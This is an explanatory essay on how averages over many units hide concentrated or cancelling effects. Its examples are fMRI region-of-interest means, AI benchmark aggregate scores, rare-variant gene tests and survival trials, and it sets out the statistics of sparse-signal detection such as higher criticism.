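# Why averaging over large groups hides concentrated effects: brain-region averages and AI benchmark scores

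## What a brain-region average and a benchmark score have in common

An average can stay close to normal while a few members of the group are far from it. Suppose a food warehouse keeps 200 freezers at −20 °C, and four of them break down and warm to 5 °C. The average rises by only half a degree, to −19.5 °C. If opening the doors moves the average by a degree on an ordinary day, a manager who reads only the average has no reason to look further, and the food in the four freezers spoils. The average would also be −19.5 °C if every freezer ran half a degree warm, but then no food would spoil.

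A freezer is the *unit* in this example, the smallest thing measured separately. The four breakdowns are a *concentrated effect*, one that occurs in a small share of the units. Two hundred slightly warm freezers would be a *diffuse effect*, a weak one spread over most of the units. Averaging shrinks a 25-degree fault to half a degree, which is *dilution*. If four other freezers had dropped to −45 °C at the same time, the average would have been exactly −20 °C, which is *cancellation*.

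Neuroscientists use averages of this kind to summarize the signal from a whole region of the brain. Developers and buyers of AI systems use them to summarize thousands of test answers in one score. Some of what brain researchers have learned about their averages may also apply to benchmark scores, although the two practices developed separately.

### How a brain scan becomes one number

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through the blood supply. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes how neurons that work harder use more energy, and more oxygen-rich blood flows to them. This raises the ratio of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which increases the scanner's signal. The signal peaks five or six seconds after the stimulus and returns to baseline after about twelve.

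A brain scan divides the brain into *voxels*, small cubes of tissue. One image contains roughly 100,000 voxels, and one experiment yields hundreds to thousands of images, so each voxel has a record of its signal over time. The analyst works out what signal a responding voxel should show during a task, given the signal's slow rise and fall, and estimates how strongly each voxel's record follows that pattern. Subtracting the estimate for an easy version of the task from the estimate for a hard version gives one number per voxel and person, which measures how much more that voxel responded when the task was hard.

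A *region of interest* is a set of voxels that researchers analyse together, often because an anatomical atlas marks them as one structure or because earlier studies found activity there. The simplest analysis takes their mean. In Andy's Brain Book's *fMRI Tutorial #9*, the student selects the paracingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner side of the frontal lobe, from an atlas. The software prints the mean over every voxel in the fold for each of the study's 26 people. A statistical test on these means finds no significant difference between hard and easy trials. The tutorial's explanation is that the fold is very large and may contain several regions with different functions, though an effect too weak to detect in 26 people would have led to the same result. The next exercise replaces the fold with a sphere of 5 mm radius around a point where another study found a peak.

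Researchers average over a region partly because a single voxel's signal is noisy, and random fluctuations tend to offset one another in a mean. The *standard error* of a mean measures how far it would typically fall from the true value across repeated samples. For *n* independent measurements, it equals their standard deviation divided by √*n*, so the mean of 100 voxels with independent noise would be a tenth as noisy as one voxel. Averaging over a real region reduces noise by less, because neighbouring voxels share some of their fluctuations.

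The larger gain comes from running fewer tests. Researchers conventionally accept a result at *p* < .05, a threshold that a voxel with no effect passes one time in twenty. The psychologist Yarkoni points out in *specificity statistics for ROI analyses* that 100,000 tests at this threshold give about 5,000 positive results by chance. Even at *p* < .001, chance could produce up to 100, according to Soares and colleagues. Brain researchers therefore apply a multiple-comparison correction, a stricter threshold for each voxel that reduces false positives. The correction also lowers *power*, the probability that a test detects a real effect. Scientists conventionally aim for power of at least 80%, and Munafò, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Power and design considerations in imaging research*, name the strict voxel-by-voxel threshold as one reason fMRI studies fall short of it.

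A strict significance threshold can severely reduce statistical power. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, consider a study of 30 people and a medium-sized correlation of 0.3 between brain signal and some trait. At *p* < .001, the study has a 4.1% chance of detecting that correlation. A researcher who tests a single region chosen in advance may use *p* < .05 instead, which raises the chance to a little over a third. But this assumes that the region's mean correlates with the trait as strongly as the individual voxels do. If only a few voxels show the effect, averaging them with the rest weakens the correlation, and the milder threshold may not make up for it.

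A regional mean also lacks *specificity*, which here means the ability to say which units carry an effect. (In medical testing the same word means the rate of true negatives.) The mean does not show which voxels inside the region responded. The analysis also leaves out all activity outside the region, so Soares and colleagues warn of "a false sense of specificity". Suppose a researcher finds that the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds to negative emotion. Yarkoni suggests also reporting what share of all the brain's voxels pass the same lenient threshold. A share of 4% is about what chance would produce with no effect anywhere else. If the share is 26%, the amygdala may be just one part of a very broad response.

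### How thousands of answers become one score

A *benchmark* for AI systems is a set of test tasks, with a way of scoring them, that a research community has adopted to compare methods. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, trace the practice to computer hardware, where buyers had to choose among more and more products. Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 16,000 items.

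Evaluators usually report the proportion of items that a system gets right. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities this proportion might describe, performance on exactly these items and performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the wider population, the standard error is again the standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is now the number of items. If a model answers 90% of MMLU's 16,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about a quarter of a percentage point, assuming the questions are independent draws from that population. The score therefore measures the mean precisely, but it doesn't show how the wrong answers are distributed.

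An *aggregate score* is one number that averages results over many items or several benchmarks. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but considers it a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other existing metric.

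Researchers compress results into average ranks, win rates and similar figures because someone comparing dozens of models on dozens of datasets cannot read every result, according to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a "general capability" scale so that it can compare models over periods in which the best ones reach the top of any one benchmark. Developers want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and companies that buy access to models want a shortlist. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that both groups watch Artificial Analysis's rankings closely, but added that buyers with a specific use in mind may prefer the scores for separate categories.

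Some practitioners interpret benchmark scores cautiously. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product development. The interviewees used benchmarks mainly to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good one was to get it adopted. One senior engineer likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is a good measurement from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Averaging also involves a value judgment. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, observe that a plain average over items implicitly treats every item as equally valuable, whatever its importance to users.

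### The comparison, term by term

| | Brain imaging | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Voxel | Item |
| Group | Region of interest | Benchmark |
| Average | Mean signal of the region | Aggregate score |
| Concentrated effect | Strong activation in a few voxels | Frequent failure on a few kinds of item |
| Diffuse effect | Slightly more signal in most voxels | Slightly more errors on most kinds of item |
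| Results by unit | Map of the response in each voxel | Record of the result on each item |

A local failure in the right-hand column might be a model that does arithmetic reliably except when a problem mixes two units of measurement. If such problems make up 1% of the benchmark, they determine only 1% of the score, just as a small active patch contributes little to the mean of a large region. The analogy is less close in other respects, because benchmark items, unlike voxels, have no neighbours, and a benchmark run tests one model, whereas an fMRI study usually averages over many people.

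### Whether anything is there, and where it is

The warehouse manager can fail in two ways. When doors open all day, the average temperature varies so much that the manager doesn't notice a half-degree change. This is a lack of statistical power. A less noisy average fixes only this first problem. If the average normally varies by no more than a tenth of a degree, the manager notices −19.5 °C at once but still cannot tell whether four freezers are broken or 200 are slightly warm.

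In brain imaging, researchers can detect more true effects if they give up some precision about where those effects lie. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* compares procedures on data from 1,000 people who performed seven tasks. Popular procedures for pinpointing small areas missed substantially more true effects than simple procedures that tested for effects on a broad scale.

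The size of this advantage depends on whether the effect is concentrated or diffuse. Cremers and colleagues simulated two versions of a brain slice with 4,713 voxels. In the concentrated version, 3.8% of the voxels correlated strongly with a behavioural trait (between 0.61 and 0.8 in absolute size). In the diffuse version, about 72% correlated weakly (0.05 to 0.14). Voxel-by-voxel tests on samples of 20 people detected 85% of the truly correlated voxels in the concentrated version, but fewer than 9% in the diffuse version even with 150 people. Because the correlations differ in both strength and spread, the comparison does not isolate the effect of spread. It does show that testing individual units easily finds a strong, concentrated effect but not a weak, diffuse one. In real scans of 485 people, the correlations between brain activity and agreeableness, a personality trait, looked much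 more like the diffuse version.

Benchmark results can also be examined either as an average score or question by question. NIST describes two tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of language models had the same average score, roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. Performance varied more between questions on the table problems than on the logic problems, and the models were also more consistent when given the same table problem again. Errors were therefore more concentrated in particular questions on the table problems and more diffuse on the logic problems, a difference that the two averages don't show.

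An evaluator needs the results for each item to locate a failure. Every benchmark run produces these results, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the score, according to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). Its authors have begun to collect item results and have more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale using only their average score on each benchmark, because item results were not available for many benchmarks.

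### A claim to test

The comparison implies that an aggregate score can hide a narrow failure of an AI system for the same reason that a region's mean can hide a small patch of activity. Part of the reason is arithmetic and holds for any set of numbers. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) illustrates this for benchmarks alone, using invented sets of item results that differ even though the average changes by the same amount in each.

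We can't settle the other part by arithmetic, because it depends on how AI systems actually fail. Their failures would have to cluster on a few kinds of input, and the clusters would have to be small enough to pass for noise in the score but serious enough to matter. Brain research doesn't assure us that they do, since the correlations with agreeableness turned out to be weak and widespread. If most AI failures are also weak and widespread, averaging over many items is a good way to detect them, and searching through individual items would miss most of them.

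## The arithmetic of diluting a concentrated effect

Whether an average reveals an effect depends on how much the effect shifts the average and how much the average fluctuates by chance. Suppose a group has *m* units. A share *ε* of them are active, meaning they carry an effect of size *δ*, and the rest carry none. Each measurement also contains random noise with standard deviation *σ*.

The average then changes by *εδ*. For the warehouse, this is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 degrees. Forty broken freezers out of 2,000 would raise the average by the same amount.

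The number of units matters for the noise. With independent noise, the standard error of the average is *σ*/√*m*, as before. Dividing the effect by the standard error gives a *z-score*:

*z* = *εδ*√*m* / *σ*

For a researcher who is looking only for an increase, *p* < .05 corresponds to a z-score above 1.645.

A larger group gives a larger z-score only if the share of active units stays the same. Adding inactive units makes the effect harder to detect. Ten active units with *δ* = 5*σ* give a z-score of 5 in a group of 100, 1.6 in a group of 1,000 and 0.16 in a group of 100,000.

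### Noise that the units share

Independent noise is a strong assumption, and neighbouring voxels, for example, violate it. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the noise in any two units. The sum of the measurements has variance *mσ*² if the noise is independent, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of units now adds *ρσ*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the mean, *σ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*m*, and the z-score becomes

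*z* = *εδ*√*m* / (*σ*√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*))

Rearranging the variance of the mean gives *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*). The term with *m* shrinks as the group grows, but *ρσ*² remains. The standard error therefore never falls below *σ*√*ρ*, and the z-score never exceeds *εδ*/(*σ*√*ρ*), no matter how large the group is.

Even a weak correlation between units makes the mean of a large group much noisier. If *ρ* is 0.1, the mean of a million units is about as noisy as the mean of ten independent ones. In a group of 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance of the mean.

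This limit may explain a puzzle about vision. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* reports that single neurons often detected weak signals as well as the whole visual system did, although pooling many neurons should do better. One proposed explanation is that the neurons share noise. In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, researchers stimulated neurons with a laser, which raised their firing rates and made their noise less correlated. They estimated that the stimulation raised the highest signal-to-noise ratio a large pool could reach by 20.1% in one condition, and that the change in firing rates alone would have raised it by 10.6%.

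Shared noise limits accuracy only if it resembles the signal, as *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy* explains for neurons that encode an animal's location. For a plain average, the harmful noise moves all units up or down together. Noise that raises half of the units and lowers the other half by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

Shared noise can even help someone who examines units one at a time. *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation* (Kotekal and Gao, 2021) analyses the model used here, in which every pair of units has the same correlation. Subtracting the group's average from each unit removes the shared fluctuation and leaves noise of about *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.9, the noise in each unit falls by about two thirds. The subtraction leaves a concentrated effect almost intact, because that effect contributes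 little to the average. An effect of equal size in every unit would be removed along with the shared noise.

### Ten strong units and 500 weak ones

Take 1,000 units with *σ* = 1, of which ten are active with *δ* = 5. The average effect is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.032, so the z-score is about 1.6, just below the threshold of 1.645. A test of the average detects the effect 47% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 between units, the z-score drops to 0.16 and the detection rate to 7%, slightly above the 5% expected with no effect.

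The alternative is to test each unit separately and correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 units has to reach *p* < .00005, which corresponds to a threshold of about 3.9. An active unit's measurement averages 5 and exceeds this threshold in 87% of cases. The search typically finds eight or nine of the ten active units, and the probability that it misses all of them is about two in a billion. A correlation of 0.1 raises this probability only to about two in a million.

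The corrected threshold also rises slowly with the number of tests. *Genetic architecture of plasma metabolome in 254,825 individuals* tests for links between 313 traits and 19,559 genes, about six million combinations. Dividing 0.05 by that number gives *p* < 8.17 × 10⁻⁹, or a z-score of about 5.6. Running six thousand times as many tests therefore raises the threshold only from 3.9 to 5.6. Averaging ten active units with six thousand times as many others would divide the z-score of their average by 78.

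Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 units are active, but only with *δ* = 0.5. The average effect is 0.25, and with independent noise the z-score is 7.9, so a test of the average almost always succeeds. The search usually fails, because each active unit has about one chance in 2,900 of exceeding 3.9, and there is only a 16% chance that at least one of the 500 does. But the advantage of averaging depends on the noise being independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the z-score falls from 7.9 to 0.8, and the test of the average detects the effect only about 20% of the time.

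### When averaging pays

If *s* units are active and the noise is independent, the z-score of the average is (*s*/√*m*) × (*δ*/*σ*). A single active unit has a z-score of *δ*/*σ*, so averaging gives a higher z-score only if *s* is greater than √*m*. For 1,000 units, √*m* is about 32, and one of the two examples is well below that and the other well above. If 32 units are active with *δ* = 2, a test of the average detects the effect 65% of the time and the corrected search 61%. The rule is only a rough guide, because it ignores shared noise and because both methods succeed if the effect is strong enough.

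The square root also appears in the theory of detecting *sparse* signals, the statisticians' term for concentrated effects. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, write the share of active units as *ε* = *m*^(−*β*). An exponent *β* of 1/2 means √*m* active units, and a larger exponent means fewer. They write the size of the effect as *δ* = *σ*√(2*r* ln *m*). If *r* is below 1, the effect is smaller than the largest value that noise alone typically produces, so a typical active unit does not stand out. If *β* is also above 1/2, there are too few active units to noticeably change a sum, so Fisher's method, which combines many tests by adding the logarithms of their *p*-values, fails.

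The statistician Ingster calculated how strong an effect has to be for any test to detect it. The smallest detectable *r* is *β* − 1/2 for *β* up to 3/4, and (1 − √(1 − *β*))² for larger *β*. Above this boundary, the best possible test makes almost no errors once *m* is large enough. Below it, every test becomes useless as *m* grows. For ten active units among 1,000, *β* is 2/3 and the boundary is at a *δ* of about 1.5*σ*. But the theory describes the limit of large *m*, and 1,000 units are far from that limit. At *δ* = 1.5*σ*, a test of the average would detect the ten units about 12% of the time and the search about 8%.

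Ingster's best test requires the researcher to know *r* and *β* in advance. Donoho and Jin proved that a method called *higher criticism* reaches the same boundary without knowing either. The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is surprisingly large.

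Higher criticism repeats Tukey's comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest result. If *F*(*α*) is the share of units with a *p*-value of at most *α*, the statistic is

HC = the maximum over *α* of √*m* (*F*(*α*) − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

Trying many levels makes it more likely that at least one result will exceed the threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Tukey suggested 2 for a single level. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), a review by the same two statisticians, gives 3.17 for 1,000 tests and a slightly modified version of the statistic.

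The review also simulates a million units, of which 1,000 are active with *δ* = 2. The average has a z-score of 2, which is promising but far from conclusive. The search needs a threshold of about 5.3 and finds an active unit only about 36% of the time. Higher criticism counts the units above a cutoff instead of judging each one, so it can use a lower cutoff. About 32 units exceed 4 by chance, with a standard deviation of about six, and the active units add another 23, an excess of four standard deviations. In 100 repetitions, the values of the higher criticism statistic with and without active units were well separated.

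A cutoff at the effect size, 2, is less informative. About 22,750 units exceed it by chance, so the 500 or so active units above it produce an excess of only 3.2 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin showed that the most informative cutoff for weak effects is twice the effect size. Few units of either kind exceed that cutoff, but active units make up a much larger fraction of those that do.

### Sums, maxima and combined tests

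Instead of averaging the measurements, one can add up their squares, as the analysis of variance does in its simplest form. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares this sum of squares with the largest single measurement. Using the largest measurement amounts to a search with a corrected threshold. To detect a single active unit among *m* units, the effect must be on the order of *m*^(1/4) for the sum of squares and √(2 ln *m*) for the largest measurement. For 100,000 units, these expressions are about 18 and 5.

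The sum of squares is close to the best possible test if more than about √*m* of the *m* units are active. The maximum is the best choice only for very concentrated effects, with fewer than about *m*^(1/4) active units (ten, if *m* is 10,000). Between these two thresholds, higher criticism does better than either test.

The table gives each test's chance of detecting the effect among 1,000 units with independent noise, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. For the search, detection means finding at least one active unit.

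| Test | 10 units at *δ* = 5 | 32 units at *δ* = 2 | 500 units at *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 65% | over 99% |
| Unit-by-unit search | over 99% | 61% | 16% |
| Sum of squares | over 99% | 86% | 84% |
| Average and search together | over 99% | 75% | over 99% |

A researcher usually doesn't know in advance whether an effect is concentrated or diffuse, as *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025) points out, and a test designed for one kind may miss the other. A simple precaution, shown in the last row of the table, is to run both the average and the search, each at *p* < .025. The stricter thresholds reduce power only slightly, because the two tests tend to detect effects on different occasions. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) proves that the results of a similar pair of tests become independent as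 the number of units grows. The pair is then at least as powerful as either test alone at half the significance level.

### How geneticists met the same problem

A *rare variant* is a difference in DNA that occurs in, say, fewer than 1% of the copies of a gene. So few people carry any one rare variant that a test of it alone has little power. *The Power of Gene-Based Rare Variant Methods to Detect Disease-Associated Variation* (Moutsianas, Agarwala and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a variant with a frequency of 0.5% that triples the risk of a disease. A study of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for single variants, *p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists therefore pool the rare variants within each gene. This also reduces the number of tests to about 20,000, one per gene, which allows a looser threshold of *p* < 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

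The simplest pooled test, the *burden test*, adds up the rare variants that each person carries in a gene and checks whether the total is related to the disease. *Identification of Rare Causal Variants in Sequence-Based Studies* notes that this test assumes every variant has essentially the same effect. If only a few variants matter, the others dilute their effect.

*Efficient Utilization of Rare Variants for Detection of Disease-Related Genomic Regions* measured this dilution in a simulation. Out of 50,000 people, it compared the 500 with the highest values of a trait to the 500 with the lowest, at a gene that explained 0.5% of the trait's variation. When 10% of the variants affected the trait, two tests that pooled all the variants had a power of 7.4% and 10.5%, while three tests that grouped them more selectively had a power between 29.7% and 64.1%. Pooling all the variants worked better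 when most of them affected the trait. *Efficient Utilization* proposed the selective tests itself, but a broader review, *Pooled Association Tests for Rare Genetic Variants* (2012), found a similar result in simulations of over 10,000 genetic models: in medium-sized studies, pooled tests had low power unless a high proportion of the variants were causal.

Real genes may often be closer to the unfavourable case. According to *Comparison of single-marker and multi-marker tests in rare variant association studies*, the most realistic assumption is that at most 5% or 10% of a gene's rare variants affect a trait. In the paper's simulations, pooled tests still had more power than single-variant tests when the effects were small, but less when the effects were large, much as in the example with 1,000 units.

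Geneticists also developed *variance-component tests*, which do not assume that all variants act in the same direction. The best known is the sequence kernel association test (SKAT). *Comparison of multiple single-nucleotide variant association tests in a meta-analysis* describes how SKAT treats the variants' effects as random numbers with mean zero and tests whether their variance is also zero. A variant that raises the risk and one that lowers it both increase the variance, just as 5 and −5 have the same square.

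Moutsianas and colleagues compared eleven pooled tests on simulated data from 3,000 people. When half of the causal variants raised the risk and half lowered it, tests that assumed a single direction had less than 5% power at *p* < .0001. Variance-component tests, and tests that combined both approaches, had about 10% power, so they would still have missed about nine in ten genes.

Variants with no effect dilute the signal of variance-component tests too, so the results depend on which variants researchers include, as *RAREsim2* notes. These tests also don't show whether the variants in a gene tend to raise or lower a trait, which is why *Genetic insights into lipoprotein(a) lowering and reproductive and offspring health outcomes* runs both kinds of test but bases its main analysis on the burden test.

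### Effects that cancel

Averaging hides opposite effects more completely than diluted ones. A diluted effect still shifts the average slightly, and a large enough group of independent units would reveal it. If five units rise by 5 and five others fall by 5, the average effect is exactly zero, so neither more units nor more precise measurements will help. Testing each unit for a change in either direction still finds most of the ten, at a slightly higher threshold of about 4.1, and the sum of squares is as large as if all ten had risen.

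Both problems occur in clinical trials. The log-rank test, the standard way to compare survival in two groups of patients, combines the differences from the whole trial. Kipnis, Galili and Yakhini (2026), in *lifelines-hc*, instead divide the trial into short intervals, test each one and apply higher criticism to the results. In one of their examples, a trial compared the immunotherapy drug nivolumab with chemotherapy in 582 people with lung cancer. At first, more patients on nivolumab got worse or died, and later fewer did. These effects partly cancelled in the log-rank test, which found no significant difference (*p* = .351), while higher criticism gave *p* = .001.

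In a trial of cabozantinib for prostate cancer, patients on the drug survived better between about the third and seventh months, and then the advantage disappeared. The log-rank test diluted this temporary effect and gave *p* = .262, while higher criticism gave *p* = .014. In all four trials that Kipnis and colleagues present, the log-rank test missed a difference that only higher criticism or another specialized method found. But they chose the trials to demonstrate their software, so the examples don't show how often this happens. For three of the trials, including both cancer trials described here, they also had to reconstruct the patients' data from published survival curves.

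Cancellation resembles *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. Suppose hospital A cures 95% of its mild cases and 70% of its severe ones, while hospital B cures 90% and 60%. Hospital A has the higher cure rate for both, but if 900 of A's 1,000 patients are severe cases and only 100 of B's 1,000 are, A cures 72.5% of its patients overall and B cures 87%.

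The hospitals' totals differ in the wrong direction because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. Cancellation can happen even when the mix is the same, as long as some effects are positive and others negative. Suppose someone measures the same units before and after a change and gives each unit the same weight both times. If the average rises in every subgroup, the overall average must rise too, so Simpson's paradox cannot occur, but gains in some units can still cancel losses in others.

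### Detection without location

As in the warehouse example, a significant average doesn't identify which units are active. In the group of 1,000, an average effect of 0.25 could come from 500 units at 0.5, 50 units at 5, or all 1,000 at 0.25, and the expected z-score is 7.9 in each case. The sum of squares distinguishes these cases better because it grows with the strength of individual effects. It doesn't identify the active units either, as Arias-Castro and colleagues note about the analysis of variance.

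Finding the active units is a separate task. In genetics, *Beyond Rare-Variant Association Testing* describes it as the next step after a pooled test has pointed to a gene. It is also the next step when someone monitoring many data streams detects a change. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) tests procedures for identifying which streams changed. When a small change affected only a few streams, noise from the others diluted the signal, and all the procedures had low power.

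Some effects are detectable even though no method can reliably locate them. Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper maps a range of weak, concentrated effects like this. In the example with a million units, higher criticism detects the effect from the roughly 55 units above 4, but more than half of those exceed 4 by chance. Diffuse effects can be just as hard to locate. With 500 active units at 0.5 and 500 inactive ones, the average makes it almost certain that an effect exists. But the best rule for judging a single unit from its own measurement, which is to call it active if it exceeds 0.25, is right only 60% of the time.

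## Averaging over brain regions: what it misses and what it finds

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned in *Region of interest analysis for fMRI* (2007) that averaging over a large anatomical region can hide real activity. If only a few of the region's voxels respond to a task, noise from the rest may obscure their signal. The dilution formula *εδ* gives the size of the loss, but using it requires knowing what share of the voxels respond and how strongly. Researchers rarely know either number, so they have used real scans to compare different ways of summarizing a region.

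### Ten summaries of one region

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Seeking Optimal Region-Of-Interest (ROI) Single-Value Summary Measures for fMRI Studies*, compared ten ways of summarizing a brain region's response as one number. They work in imaging genetics, which looks for links between genes and brain activity. Testing every genetic variant against every voxel would require an enormous number of tests, so they wanted a single value per person that preserved as much of the region's response as possible.

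Their main test involved 100 people with schizophrenia and 100 healthy controls. Everyone watched a number from 1 to 4 appear every two seconds. In the easy blocks they pressed the key for the current number, and in the hard blocks they pressed the key for the number shown two steps earlier. Earlier studies had found that when patients perform this task as well as controls do, they show more activity than controls in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, so a difference there should show up in a good summary. Tong and colleagues split the participants into two halves, each with 50 patients and 50 controls. They matched the groups for age, sex, estimated IQ, handedness, task performance and the stability of the scanner's signal, and then checked which summaries showed the difference in both halves.

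The table gives the results for the large anatomical region, which they took from a brain atlas.

| Summary of the region | Difference found in both halves? |
|---|---|
| Mean of all voxels | No |
| Median of all voxels | No |
| Mean weighted by the region's main pattern of activity | No |
| Mean of the most active 5%, 10% or 25% of voxels | Yes |
| Single most active voxel (the peak) | No |
| Mean of the 10, 20 or 50 most active voxels around the peak | Yes |
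| Mean of a small sphere around the peak | Yes |
| Mean of the voxels whose signal closely follows the peak's | Yes |
| Mean of the active cluster that contains the peak | No |
| Number of voxels in that cluster | No |

All four successful summaries average a limited set of highly active voxels. The plain mean failed, as Poldrack's warning would suggest. Voxel-by-voxel tests within the same region, the finest scale, also failed in both halves of the sample (*p* = .24 and *p* = .19), although they found the difference in all 200 people together (*p* = .04 after correction for multiple comparisons).

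An intermediate scale worked best because it gave the largest difference between patients and controls relative to the spread between people. For the plain mean, the difference was 0.03 and the spread 0.13, a ratio of 0.23. For the peak voxel, the difference was 0.21 and the spread 0.56, a ratio of 0.38. For the voxels that closely followed the peak, the difference was 0.15 and the spread 0.25, a ratio of 0.60. Averaging a few voxels near the peak therefore kept most of the peak's difference and removed more than half of its spread. The plain mean had even less spread but lost most of the difference. With these figures, a study that used the plain mean would need roughly seven times as many people as one that used the voxels that followed the peak to be equally convincing.

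Tong and colleagues also averaged the standardized effect sizes (the difference divided by the spread) from this experiment and a smaller one, in which 28 patients and 28 controls did a different task. The plain mean of the anatomical region gave an effect size of 0.38. Even a crude filter, which left out the voxels that did not respond at *p* < .05 in each person, reduced the dilution, raising the mean's effect size to 0.44 and the median's from 0.25 to 0.40. The four successful summaries reached about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. Filtering hardly improved them because they already left out most inactive voxels.

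The choice of summary mattered less in a small region. Tong and colleagues also tried a sphere with a radius of 10 mm, centred on a point that a meta-analysis of earlier studies had linked to the task. The difference appeared in both halves with at least seven of the ten summaries, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the plain mean was among them. A small region in the right place contains few inactive voxels to dilute the effect. But the larger region's most active spot fell inside the sphere in only 17.5% of people. Placing the sphere also depends on earlier research into the same comparison. For a dataset about a gene that affects the brain chemical dopamine, Tong and colleagues had to centre it on a different point.

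Summaries based on the most active voxels can be biased upward, because the highest of many noisy values is usually too high. If the patients' scans were noisier than the controls', their peaks would be higher even if brain activity were identical. Matching the groups for signal stability guards against this. Tong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to test whether the two groups' peaks lay in different places, and found no significant difference. They chose each person's voxels by their response to the task, not by the difference between groups, which avoids the worst form of circular selection.

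The comparison with voxel-by-voxel tests slightly favored the summaries, however. Each of the ten summaries only had to reach *p* < .05, while the voxel tests had to pass a corrected threshold. That is fair if a researcher picks one summary in advance, but not if they try all ten and report the best. In the gene dataset, with 216 people, the voxel tests found a difference at *p* = .01 after correction, while only one of the ten summaries found it in a cluster of voxels that the task activated. In another dataset, which included patients' siblings, the voxel tests found nothing significant (*p* = .13), but three summaries found a significant difference in every type of region.

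Tong and colleagues repeated the main comparison on 1,000 random draws of 50 patients and 50 controls and got almost identical results. This shows that the result didn't depend on one particular selection of people. It doesn't show that the result would hold for other patients, because every draw came from the same 200 people.

### Finding each person's own voxels

If activity peaks in different places in different people, a fixed set of coordinates will mix active and inactive voxels in most of them. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to measuring the Gulf Stream. The point where the current leaves the American coast can shift by as much as a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers find the current by water temperature or satellite before they take measurements. Brain-imaging researchers use a *functional localizer* in the same way, to find a region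 in each person before measuring its response.

A localizer is a short scan used only to find the relevant voxels in one person. To find the *fusiform face area*, for example, a researcher shows the person faces and objects and marks the adjoining voxels in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that respond more strongly to faces. In a separate scan, the same person sees the pictures being studied, and the researcher averages the response of the marked voxels. Some voxels may have been marked only because of noise in the first scan, but the noise in the second scan is independent, so selecting those voxels does not bias the average upward.

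Localizers can find areas that disappear in a group average. The fusiform face area often fails to show up in group analyses although every individual clearly has one, according to *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods*, a page by EvLab, an MIT language laboratory. In a comparison presented by Saxe and colleagues, the face area responded more strongly to faces and less strongly to other things when researchers marked it in each person separately than when they marked it on the group's average map. The area marked on the group map included neighbouring voxels with other functions, which diluted the contrast.

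Averaging over a region helps most when the effect is small. Another area, on the side of the brain towards the back, responds to pictures of bodies. In the right hemisphere, it responds slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A voxel-by-voxel analysis of the whole brain in twelve people missed this difference, but an analysis with a localizer detected it. Laboratories in Wales and the United States both found the effect, using different pictures and scanners. One averaged all the voxels in the area and the other only a small cube around the peak, so the result does not seem to depend on exactly how much of the area researchers include.

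The method also has prominent critics. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that a separate localizer scan can be unnecessary and can give a biased and overly narrow picture. After Saxe and colleagues defended the method, Friston and Henson (2006) set out the disagreement in more detail in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*. They accept that active areas lie in different places in different people, but they reject both averaging over all the voxels that a localizer marks and using a separate scan to mark them.

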